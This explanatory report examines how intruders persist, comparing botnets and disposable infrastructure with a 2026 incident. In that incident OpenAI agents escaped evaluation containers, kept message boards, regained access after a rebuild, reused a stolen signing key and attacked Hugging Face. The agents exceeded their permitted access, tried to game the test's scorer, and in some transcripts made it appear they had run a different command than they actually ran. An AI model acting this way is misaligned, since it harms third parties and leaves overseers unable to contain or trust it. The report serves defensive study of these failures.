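The equation also assumes that a cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable again. That fits a camera that still has its factory password, but not one whose owner has changed it. The equation also leaves out operators who add infections from outside, and Griffioen found that Mirai survived this way. With β at 0.3 and δ at 0.4, the infection should die out, but if operators infect 1% of the clean machines each day, about 8% of all machines will stay infected.

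Finally, the equation treats β and δ as constant, which is hard to defend over long periods. Asghari and colleagues tried fitting epidemic models to the Conficker data and rejected them. A standard version fitted reasonably well, but it assumed that no machine catches the worm twice, which they knew to be false. For some countries, several combinations of rates fitted the data equally well, so the team could not tell from the fitted rates whether a cleanup campaign had worked.

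Even so, Mozi, a botnet of routers and similar devices that appeared in 2019, is a clear real example of a population outliving its members. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the infected devices a program that deleted the malware and took its place. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, monitored the botnet in 2025 and still found about 12,500 infected devices on an average day, although many people had described the takedown as complete. An earlier study had found about 17,000 in 2022.

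The median Mozi infection lasted only about ten hours, yet the total number of infected devices stayed fairly stable for months. Nobody appeared to be running the botnet. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions of the malware and no new instructions, and the most recent security flaw it exploited dated from 2022. Mirai had depended on a central server to install the malware on each new victim, whereas every device infected with Mozi carries a copy and passes it on directly. This may help explain why Mozi kept going without operators.

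The average infection lasted 49 hours, much longer than the median. If every infection had the same constant chance of removal, a mean of 49 hours would imply a median of about 34, so removal must be much slower on some devices than on others. These long-lived devices also help keep the botnet connected. Mozi's devices keep lists of others they can contact, and 83 devices that stayed active throughout the measurements appeared at some point in the lists of 71% of the rest. Mohammed and colleagues think that removing such devices could seriously disrupt the network. Persistence on a very small number of machines may therefore matter to the botnet's survival.

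They also warn that Mozi's operators could revive it. The devices it infected still follow old instructions to report to a web address that remains registered but appears to be offline.

### Intruders who stay for months

Botnets are fairly easy to notice, because a program that spreads has to keep contacting other machines. Intruders who break into a particular organisation can be much quieter. Security companies measure "dwell time", the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its detection.

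*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The long-term trend is still strongly downward, as Fixed Intel puts the figure for 2015 at 146 days. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In such cases persistence has little to do with malware, because the employer gives the workers their accounts.

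BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used for espionage, went undetected for nearly 400 days. Attackers put it on network equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. Kutscher describes it as in-memory malware that routinely survives reboots and standard cleanup, so a restart does not always clear a program that runs in memory. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so when they discover intruders who have been there for a year, they have no record of how they got in and can't be sure of closing the same route.

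These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated, so the longest stays may be missing. They also measure time only until detection, which may come well before eviction. But they do show that skilled human attackers commonly survive for months inside defended networks. In Kutscher's account, defenders mostly struggle to find the intruder and work out how far it has spread, which is a serious problem but a different one from being unable to stop an intruder they have already located.

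How long attackers stay is also a poor measure of harm. Espionage groups last because they avoid doing anything conspicuous. Ransomware groups aim for immediate impact. They make an organisation's data unusable and demand payment, and in 2025 they increasingly destroyed backups and the systems needed for recovery. The victim may face permanent losses even if the attackers left the same day.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

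Mirai could spread so widely because it needed almost nothing from the machines it infected. Most of them scanned for new victims at an estimated rate of less than 250 bytes a second, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a sign of limited computing power or slow connections. A large AI model, by contrast, can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Copying 500 gigabytes at ten megabytes a second takes about 14 hours, and the copy is useless without hardware powerful enough to run it. There are far fewer such machines than cheap cameras, and their owners have a financial reason to notice when someone else is using them.

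In the model, this means a lower β and probably a higher δ, so it should be much harder for an AI system to sustain a population of copies than it was for Mirai. But persistence could also matter more for an AI system. A worm can keep spreading despite losing machines if it can infect replacements within minutes, but a system that needs most of a day and an expensive new host for each copy is closer to the top row of the table, where holding on to a machine determines whether the population survives.

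An AI system could spread without copying its weights by distributing only a small program that sends requests to a model elsewhere. Kutscher reports that some malware already queries language models while it runs, in order to evade detection. Spreading this way solves the problem of size but has a weakness like VPNFilter's, because the program depends on a server that somebody can shut down or cut off.

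Ordinary malware also can't adapt unless a person rewrites it. When defenders blocked the 250 addresses Conficker generated each day, its developers had to design a version that generated 50,000, and after they abandoned the worm it never changed again. Mozi has been trying the same old security flaws for years. A capable AI agent might look for new ones, or notice that its copies were disappearing and change how it hid them. The rates β and δ would then depend on how quickly the agent and the defenders adapted to each other, and a model with constant rates could not predict the outcome.

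The harmlessness of abandoned botnets is only weak evidence about AI. Conficker's machines depended on orders that never came, and cutting them off from the malware's authors removed most of the danger. An AI agent that carried its goals and its ability to plan with it would not need orders.

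## Do disposable and regularly rebuilt machines prevent persistence?

Conficker and Mozi lasted partly because people kept using the same computers and routers for years and seldom cleaned them. AI agents, by contrast, often work on disposable machines that the operator builds from scratch, so an intruder's changes to one machine shouldn't carry over to the next. This is a strong defence against persistence on a machine, but a much weaker one against re-entry or anything the intruder left elsewhere.

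### How a rebuild removes an intruder

With immutable infrastructure, nobody modifies a running machine. *REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes how a company installs a security patch under this approach. The company builds new machines that already contain the patch, tests them automatically and gradually moves its traffic over to them. Since staff have no reason to log in and change a running machine, the company can disable remote login, and any change that does appear is suspicious.

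Ephemeral infrastructure means that machines have short lives. An immutable machine may still run for a year, which would give an intruder a year on it. Operators who use both ideas follow a cycle:

1. **Trusted image.** The operator prepares a master copy of the operating system and software, and every machine starts as a copy of it. The image removes nothing by itself, but it determines what each rebuild returns to.
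2. **Short-lived machine.** The operator starts a machine from the image and limits how long it can run. An intruder can still use the machine in that time, but its stay will end even if nobody notices it.
3. **Destruction.** The operator deletes the machine with its running processes, memory and local files. This removes persistence on that machine, including programs set to start automatically and accounts that exist only there. It also removes persistence across sessions if the agent's notes were on the local disk.
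4. **Replacement.** The operator builds the next machine from the image. Restoring a backup of the old machine could bring the intruder's changes back.

An AI can still persist through copies if other machines hold them when one machine is replaced or rebuilt. Replacing or rebuilding a machine also doesn't change an agent's persistence at its task, so the next agent may well look for the same forbidden route.

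Destroying a container or virtual machine also leaves the physical computer underneath it running, so an intruder that had broken through to that computer or altered its firmware would still be there. NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (sensitive but unclassified government information) therefore includes reinstalling the firmware in a full rebuild, along with the operating system, applications and patches. NIST, the US standards institute, issued this guidance in 2021 and replaced it in May 2026.

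NIST points out that operators can rebuild machines periodically without first finding out whether anyone has compromised them. This is a considerable advantage because defenders often fail to notice an intruder for weeks or months.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has matched an earlier NIST control on "non-persistence" to the attack techniques it protects against. All seven entries concern changes on a machine, such as additions to server software or programs that run when someone logs on, and none concerns stolen passwords.

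### Self-cleansing servers

Arun Sood and colleagues at George Mason University developed this approach for servers and called it Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance, or SCIT. They assume that some intrusions will succeed and try to limit how long each one lasts. Nagarajan and Sood's *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface* gives an example with eight virtual servers, five online and three being cleaned. Each server stays online for a fixed "exposure time". The system then shuts it down and reloads it from a clean image while another server takes its place. It does this on schedule, whether or not anyone has detected an intrusion.

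Websites seem able to use short exposure times without slowing down much. In *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*, Bangalore and Sood (2009) reduced exposure to less than a minute and found little increase in response time in load tests.

There is less evidence about how much this improves security. Nagarajan and Sood tested it by attacking a server with ready-made exploits. Replacing the server took 44 seconds. If the replacement came while the intruder was guessing passwords, the intruder had to find the new server and start guessing again, which took another 166 seconds. The test left out the time needed to develop an exploit, which is often a large part of an attack. That omission matters less for re-entry, because a returning intruder has already developed the exploit.

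They also measured the server's "attack surface", the parts of a system that an attacker could use. They counted 1,537 components on a fresh system, 1,565 after four hours of use and about 1,700 after 32 days. These numbers are hard to interpret because the test machine was a consumer PC running Windows Vista, every component counted equally, and about half of the growth over 32 days was additional windows on the screen. A list of specific security problems, such as services that an attacker could tamper with, is more informative. It grew from six entries after four hours to 68 after 32 days. But these problems came from ordinary use, so the comparison shows that systems become easier to attack as they age, but not how well rotation keeps intruders out. Sood is also affiliated with SCIT Labs, a company named after the technique.

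### "Distributed, immutable, ephemeral"

The security executive Sounil Yu has turned disposability into a general design rule that systems should be distributed, immutable and ephemeral (DIE). TechTarget's *Experts say CIA security triad needs a DIE model upgrade* reports on his presentation of it at the 2020 RSA Conference, a security industry event. Yu argues that each property reduces the need for a traditional kind of protection. For example, a login code that expires after 30 seconds doesn't have to stay secret for long. If a system should never change, defenders can treat every change as bad without working out what it does.

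He argues that attackers usually want to establish persistence, which is very hard on something short-lived. He supports this with reasoning and analogies, but doesn't measure whether organisations that follow the rule suffer fewer or shorter intrusions. Kelly Shortridge, a security specialist whom TechTarget also interviewed, made the more modest claim that short-lived services limit the time an attacker has to steal data.

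Yu borrows a comparison from cloud engineering. Some systems are like pets, which their owners name and treat when ill, and others are like cattle, which their owners replace. He wants organisations to have fewer pets, and suggests that a simple way to spot them is to check how long each machine has been running. But he says "we will always have pets". In The CyberWire's *Cyber Resiliency with Sounil Yu* (2022), he describes a spectrum on which nothing is completely disposable, and says organisations must secure whatever remains in the traditional way.

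### How long an intruder is present

The benefit of rebuilding depends on how quickly the intruder can return. Suppose an operator rebuilds a machine every T hours and the intruder needs s hours to regain access, with s less than T. In each cycle, the machine is clean for the first s hours and compromised for the remaining T − s. The intruder is therefore present for this share of the time:

(T − s)/T

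| Time between rebuilds (T) | Re-entry takes 1 hour | Re-entry takes 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 88% |
| 24 hours | 96% | 17% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 0% |

In the last cell, s is greater than T, so the operator destroys the machine before the intruder can get in. NIST aims for this by recommending lifetimes too short for adversaries to exploit a weakness. Otherwise, rebuilding can achieve little. For example, switching from weekly to daily rebuilds hardly affects an intruder who can return within an hour.

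The SCIT experiments show how much the choice of exposure time, T, matters. Nagarajan and Sood used a four-hour exposure time when they measured attack surface. If an intruder took 166 seconds to re-enter after each rebuild, it would be present on such a server almost 99% of the time. Bangalore and Sood's exposure time was under a minute, so the same intruder would never have long enough to get in.

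Closing the attacker's way in works for any T. In *Survivor*, Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2019) note that a restored system has the same vulnerabilities as before, so it can enter "a loop of infections and recoveries". Operators often can't fix the vulnerability immediately, because they haven't identified it or no patch exists yet. The team's prototype therefore restores a compromised service and removes some of its privileges. A web server might lose permission to write files, so it could still show pages but not log visitors. In tests, services kept working even when the attackers reinfected them. Operators can restore the privileges once they have patched the system.

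Destroying a machine also destroys any evidence it holds of how an intruder got in. Operators of disposable machines need to send their logs somewhere else if they want to find the gap.

The value of s can also fall over time. An agent might need 20 hours to find a gap in the network controls, but if it leaves a description where the next agent can read it, that agent might need only an hour. With daily rebuilds, this raises the share of time that agents have unauthorised access from 17% to 96%, even though no program survives a rebuild. Persistence across sessions can therefore undo most of the benefit of removing persistence on a machine.

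### Whether to rebuild at random times

A fixed schedule may also help the intruder. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the contest as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a computer or a password. Either player can take control at any time, and neither automatically sees when the other has moved. Each player's score is the time they hold the resource minus a penalty for each move, and each tries to maximize it. If the defender moves at regular intervals and the attacker learns the schedule, the attacker can move just after each reset and keep control most of the time. Random intervals remove this advantage.

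In the basic game, moves take effect immediately. If re-entry is slow and the intruder notices every rebuild, random timing can make things worse for the defender. Suppose the intruder needs 20 hours to re-enter and rebuilds come at completely random times, once every 24 hours on average. The intruder is then present about 43% of the time, compared with 17% on a fixed daily schedule, because some gaps between rebuilds are much longer than a day. Defenders who want unpredictability could avoid this by varying the interval but setting a maximum.

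Easy rebuilds also help the defender in this game. If the defender's moves take far fewer resources than the attacker's, the defender can move so often that continuing isn't worthwhile for the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues expected virtual machines to help, since refreshing one is much easier than reinstalling everything on a physical computer. This argument is weaker against an AI agent that needs only a little computing time for each further attempt, or that ignores the resources it uses.

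Even an intruder who is present for only 17% of each day has four hours, which may be plenty for stealing a database.

Frequent rebuilding could be more effective against persistence through copies, because each copy has to reproduce before the operator destroys its machine. If copying a model's weights to a new machine takes 14 hours, a daily rebuild leaves the new copy at most ten hours to copy itself again, which isn't enough. A population confined to such machines would die out. However, connections inside a datacentre can be far faster, and the weights may already be in shared storage that the rebuild doesn't erase.

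### What outlives the machine

Operators can treat machines as disposable only because they store everything important elsewhere. An intruder can use the same places, which fall into four broad categories.

Stolen credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are the simplest way to keep access after a machine is rebuilt. A password copied from a machine still works after the operator destroys the machine. Van Dijk and colleagues treat passwords and keys as resources that need their own resets. They also note that an attacker can check whether a stolen password still works by trying to log in, while an owner who changes it doesn't learn whether it was stolen. NIST suggests shortening the period for which credentials are valid, sometimes at random.

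Resetting parts of a system at different times may not evict an intruder. Suppose a company rebuilds a server every midnight and changes its password every noon. An intruder on the server at noon can read the new password and use it to log in again after the midnight rebuild. *Threshold FlipThem*, a study of contests over several resources, includes a "full reset" that avoids this problem, in which the defender reinstalls a whole cloud infrastructure or changes all the credentials at once. The company in this example would have to do both together to evict the intruder.

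Shared storage and caches are a second category. A cache keeps copies of data that programs need often. Polinsky, Enck and colleagues explain in *n-m-Variant Systems* (2019) that an intruder on a web server can write harmful data into the database behind it. A clean replacement server that reads this data may then be compromised without the intruder having to break in again.

Their defence sends every request to several servers built in different ways and compares what each one tries to write. If the results differ, the system writes nothing and rebuilds those servers. An intruder would have to control one server of every type to get past this check. The method assumes that no single request can compromise all the types at once, so it can't stop an attack on a weakness they share.

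Protection of this kind adds a lot of overhead. Polinsky and colleagues tested it on a wiki, assuming that 10% of the traffic was malicious. A version with two types of server could resist a sophisticated attacker for an estimated 108 seconds and handled 65% fewer requests than an unprotected system. A version with four types could resist for an estimated 12 days and handled 83% fewer. Rebuilding every server after a single request would stop an intruder from taking over servers one by one, but Polinsky and colleagues considered the overhead too high for most uses. Bangalore and Sood's rotation added much less overhead. The two experiments used different systems, but they suggest that protecting the data machines share may be harder than replacing the machines.

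If an intruder alters the trusted image used to rebuild machines, each rebuild installs the alteration on another machine, and rebuilding more often spreads it faster. NIST recommends checking essential software with cryptographic signatures, which show whether a file has changed since it was signed but not whether it was clean at the time. An authentic image can also contain an old security flaw, which is one reason NIST includes patches in a rebuild.

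The last category is the management systems that create the machines. AWS advises customers to define their infrastructure as code, keep that code in source control and let automated tools build from it. It also recommends access rules that specify who can change what. These rules matter because an intruder with enough permissions could change the design itself, or create additional machines that are not part of the rebuilding schedule. Polinsky and colleagues assume that the base image, the cloud's management software and its staff are trustworthy. Most rebuilding schemes need a similar assumption, because a rebuild can't clean the system that carries it out.

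### Agents that need memory

Rotation suits web servers because they can finish most requests in seconds. In slides on SCIT, Sood (2010) lists the length of the longest transaction among the things operators need to know in advance. An agent may work on one task for twenty hours, which is far too long for a server that the operator replaces every minute.

The operator could keep the agent's machine running for the full twenty hours, but an intruder could then stay that long too. The operator could instead save the agent's notes and session outside the machine and load them onto each replacement. Anthropic's service makes this fairly easy because it can reconstruct a run from its log. The new machine is clean, but the agent resumes with everything it had recorded, which could include a password it should not have or a plan to get around a restriction.

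Deleting the notes would solve this problem but lose the work. Checking them is difficult, because a harmful note may be an ordinary sentence. Polinsky and colleagues' method of comparing several versions is also hard to apply. It already has to ignore harmless differences such as timestamps, and two runs of the same agent can write quite different notes about the same task. Because the runs use the same weights, they might also make the same mistake, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a note is safe.

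Developers also need shared services to train and test models. Thousands of containers may need the same software packages and datasets, and their results have to be stored somewhere that outlasts them. The disposable containers in OpenAI's July 2026 tests, for example, relied on a shared package service. A developer could give each container its own copy of everything, but that would take more storage and more complicated management. Yu warns that these demands grow as systems become more disposable. For some services, a less demanding option is to let containers read from them but not write to them. That doesn't work for an agent's memory, which is only useful if the agent can write to it.

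## What happened when OpenAI's agents kept regaining access in 2026?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into systems they had no permission to use, lost that access when the company rebuilt a server, and regained it within days. The agents worked in disposable containers, so the incident shows how much persistence can add to an escape when no agent has a lasting machine of its own.

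Some of the agents were in training. Others were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, carried out most of the attack. OpenAI ran both with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities.

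Each run had its own container, and agents on different tasks were supposed to be isolated from one another. But many containers got their software from a shared package service that OpenAI hosted, which had internet access to download packages. The agents exploited flaws in this service. OpenAI gives the following sequence in its technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file, the first post on what becomes a message board |
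| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access and create two administrator accounts |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline after heavy agent activity causes an outage |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access about 47 hours after the rebuild, then start a new message board |
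| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents from a different model regain administrator access, and OpenAI starts to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym completely and connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

### Notes that outlived the containers

The agent that wrote the first note needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a request in the package service. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login for the service, so they could do this without breaking in.

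This was a very simple form of persistence across sessions. The containers closed when the runs ended, but the notes stayed on a server that nobody had intended for messages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July events. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how useful the notes became when containers unexpectedly reset to an earlier state. An agent in such a container lost its recent memory, but everything it had written on the board remained. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Some agents backed up their notes on the board so that they could recover them after a reset.

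Projects could also pass from one agent to another. The agent that founded the main July board had decided its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of findings. The second agent then coordinated work by hundreds of others.

A few agents set up scripts to act after their own runs had ended. The scripts would watch the program that scored the agents' answers and report its behavior to the board. An agent could trigger such a script only by submitting its answer, which ended its run, so it gained nothing from the result. For these experiments, coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left, and some of the experiments crashed the runs of the agents conducting them.

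These agents were plainly not trying to keep themselves running. Their behavior better fits the idea that an unfinished task gives an agent a reason to leave notes and tools for later runs, but much less reason to protect its own run. However, the agents that volunteered to sacrifice their runs often gave up little, since several of them believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

### The rebuild worked, and the agents came back

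By early July the agents had persistence, in the ordinary sense, on a machine. They had administrator accounts on the package service and had installed add-on programs that let them run commands there. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used to become administrators and built a fresh copy. According to OpenAI, this wiped the message board as a side effect.

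The agents' accounts, programs and notes on the old service were therefore gone. A few attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website by exploiting the service in a different way, and about 16 hours later they had a new message board.

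Agents probably regained access faster than the 47-hour figure suggests, because the evaluations were paused for much of that time. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July, roughly three hours before agents got back onto the internet. Other runs may have started earlier that day, since the data cover only agents that later used the board. Still, the agents seem to have needed only hours, and rebuilding a server doesn't keep out an intruder who can return that quickly.

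It is less clear what, if anything, carried over from before the rebuild, but OpenAI points to training. The research model was being trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet, and training sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions. In one training run that contributed to the model, the rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training changes a model's weights, so a habit it reinforces can reappear in a later run without any notes, and rebuilding a server can't remove it. None of the four senses of persistence quite covers a habit carried over in the weights.

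The agents may also have found the weakness again because they faced similar tasks in a similar environment. Some of Wijk and colleagues' findings support this. Two boards appeared within about five hours of each other on 8 July, using different methods, and the second board's founder did not know about the first. After discovering that it could create entries in the service, that agent took about seven hours to conclude that its task was impossible and use the entries to ask for help. This looks much more like rediscovery than memory, though training may have made it more likely. In either case, the agents returned by re-entry, because nothing they had left on the old server brought them back.

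### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. From the next day, agents used such credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run programs on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Less than 13 hours after running their first program on one server, they had administrator-level access in several groups of servers.

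Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched all of these agents, and many new participants came from further batches it launched on 10 and 11 July. People similarly kept replenishing the Mirai botnet's infections, which would otherwise have died out, but OpenAI did not know it was supplying agents to an attack.

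The agents left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that worked something like ordinary malware. It regularly fetched new instructions from a public page and sent back the results. An account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison describes "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" with a command channel that moved itself around public services. The program on the servers carried out orders from agents still running at OpenAI and was not itself a copy of the model.

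Many of those agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. A deliberate response to the attack is unlikely, because OpenAI had not yet linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Activity on the board then fell considerably, and none of the coordinators came back.

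Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one decided to wait because it thought the service was overloaded. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face also closed both routes the agents had used to run programs, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face to that day. This cleanup closed more ways back in than OpenAI's rebuild a week earlier, but it was also an easier test because most of the attackers had already stopped.

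### How a different model regained access on 19 July

On 13 July, agents had also stolen the package service's signing key. A server uses such a key to mark login credentials as genuine, so anyone with a copy can make credentials the server will accept. The agents left material from this theft in a part of the service that other agents could read.

Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found the material and used it to become administrators. They ran on a different model, which was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different later training. The earlier agents may just have stored the key where they could find it again, and OpenAI does not suggest that they left it for successors on purpose.

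OpenAI wrote that the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target" because they could make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. An implant is a program that an intruder leaves on a machine to keep access to it. Here, persistence across sessions instead kept access available to agents that had played no part in the original theft. Deleting their accounts would not have kept them out while the server still trusted the stolen key.

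However, replacing the key would have made every stolen copy useless, wherever the agents had put it. OpenAI did not replace it between 13 and 19 July because it had not noticed the theft. Many of the human intruders in Mandiant's investigations also kept their way back in because the defenders did not know about it.

The agents used the access they gained that day to take administrator control of a cluster, a group of connected machines, in OpenAI's research environment. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Much of this happened after the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

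### What eviction took

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories (storage areas) the agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers the agents had started. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. It eventually removed the package service from the research environment.

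From 9 to 13 July, the agents had also stored credentials and attack programs outside OpenAI's systems, using somebody else's account on a storage platform. OpenAI had to arrange for the removal of public files there, because rebuilding its own machines would not have deleted them.

The agents had also put an altered copy of a trusted container image into the package service. Any container that OpenAI's systems created or restarted from the altered copy would have run the agents' code automatically, so routinely replacing a container could have let the agents back in. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the copy.

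Locking down the models took longer than blocking the evaluation. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights from some point in training). OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

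OpenAI took ten days from the alert to shut down every version of the model family that it is known to have found. These were OpenAI's own files on its own systems, and no agent was hiding them. Finding copies that an AI system had made and hidden on other people's computers would presumably be much harder.

### Why the early alerts did not end it

OpenAI had three chances to react before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

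By 5 July, responders could see that somebody had administrator control of the package service, and they repaired it. But the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered, so after the repair they started more runs of the kind that had compromised the service.

Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI did not monitor its models' written reasoning during these evaluations, but it says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often openly discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitors knowing about this incident, so they might not do as well on a different one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

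OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the breach a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can resist being shut down. The agents kept going between 27 June and 4 July because people had decided to let them, and from 8 to 19 July because the people who could have stopped them did not know what was happening. OpenAI did not report any agent continuing after the company stopped the runs.

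### The agents rarely gave up, which is not the same as surviving

The research model's task persistence seems to have been an important cause of the incident. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

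Many of the unsolved tasks may have no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. This is higher than the 22% of tasks that went unsolved, perhaps because models sometimes reach the right answer in ways the test's creators didn't intend.

Task difficulty probably had an effect partly because agents spent longer on harder tasks. An agent can stop once it solves its task, but if the task is impossible, it may continue until its budget runs out, which gives it more time to explore its surroundings and find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board.

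The agents also misunderstood what they had to do. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that they found a general way to work out the flags within four hours. They could have submitted those answers and stopped, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so days of further work did not raise their scores.

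None of this made an individual agent harder to remove. An agent that tried for days still stopped when its run ended, and the research model's ability to keep working for long periods did not help its coordinators on 12 July.

### What the investigators could see

The independent investigation is valuable because OpenAI had reason to present the incident favourably. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, which they estimate cover just over 90% of agents' activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

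Their access was also limited. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and could request data but not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. They could not run the research model, and they did not check OpenAI's own report.

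There was so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and could not rule out deliberate deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice.

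The investigation ended with 13 July and did not cover the rise of the first board in May or the events of 19 July. This is its most important limit on the question of persistence, because it leaves OpenAI as the only source for the clearest case of agents inheriting access. Wijk and colleagues did see signs that the board outlasted its first users. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered it and adopted a method the earlier agents had invented for proving who had written a message.

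### Did the agents try to copy their own weights?

Neither report describes the agents trying to copy their own weights. This is some evidence that they didn't try, since both describe many other unauthorised actions, including several that would embarrass OpenAI.

The lack of reported attempts to copy weights is not strong evidence that there were none. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across their transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people, tampering with records and attacking other targets, but they did not search for attempts to copy weights. The transcripts also end before 19 July, when agents had their most extensive access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI does not say whether the agents could have reached any weights that day, or whether it looked for attempts.

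Self-exfiltration is fairly unlikely in this case because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI was running, and a copy of the model on somebody else's hardware would not have helped. Some were willing to end their own runs to get information about the scorer. A model with a different goal might have used the same access very differently, so the incident doesn't show that agents with this much access will generally not exfiltrate the weights.

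### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI's agents had got out in smaller ways before July. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach files on the internet, but accidentally left a file in the package service. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used exposed credentials to set up two small applications that could relay their requests to other websites. The applications were on Hugging Face's public hosting service. Such an application can outlast the run that created it because it sits on another company's servers. OpenAI has no evidence that these applications played a part in the July attack.

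Other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues, who cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. This suggests that the behaviour is not limited to one model or one package service. A board like this can outlast the agents that created it wherever agents share a writable service that nobody regularly clears.

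### A campaign or a contained incident?

One reading is that persistence turned a series of brief escapes into a campaign, and Cotra's personal view of the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* supports this. She was struck that the agents' projects lasted for several agent "lifetimes", whereas the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier typically involved one agent altering a test or finding an answer file. She worries that the next step could be a hidden rogue deployment that maintains itself inside an AI company, and in late August she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months.

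The events of 19 July fit this reading best, since one group of agents gained administrator access using material that another had left. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, because most of it took place over about two days among agents that were running at the same time. The board let agents talk to each other while running and leave information for later runs, but only leaving information for later runs is persistence. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, which suggests that cooperation was at least as important as survival.

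It is also unclear how much the surviving notes and keys sped up the agents. On 8 July they regained internet access even though the rebuild had wiped their notes. Given more time, the agents of 19 July might have found their own way to become administrators.

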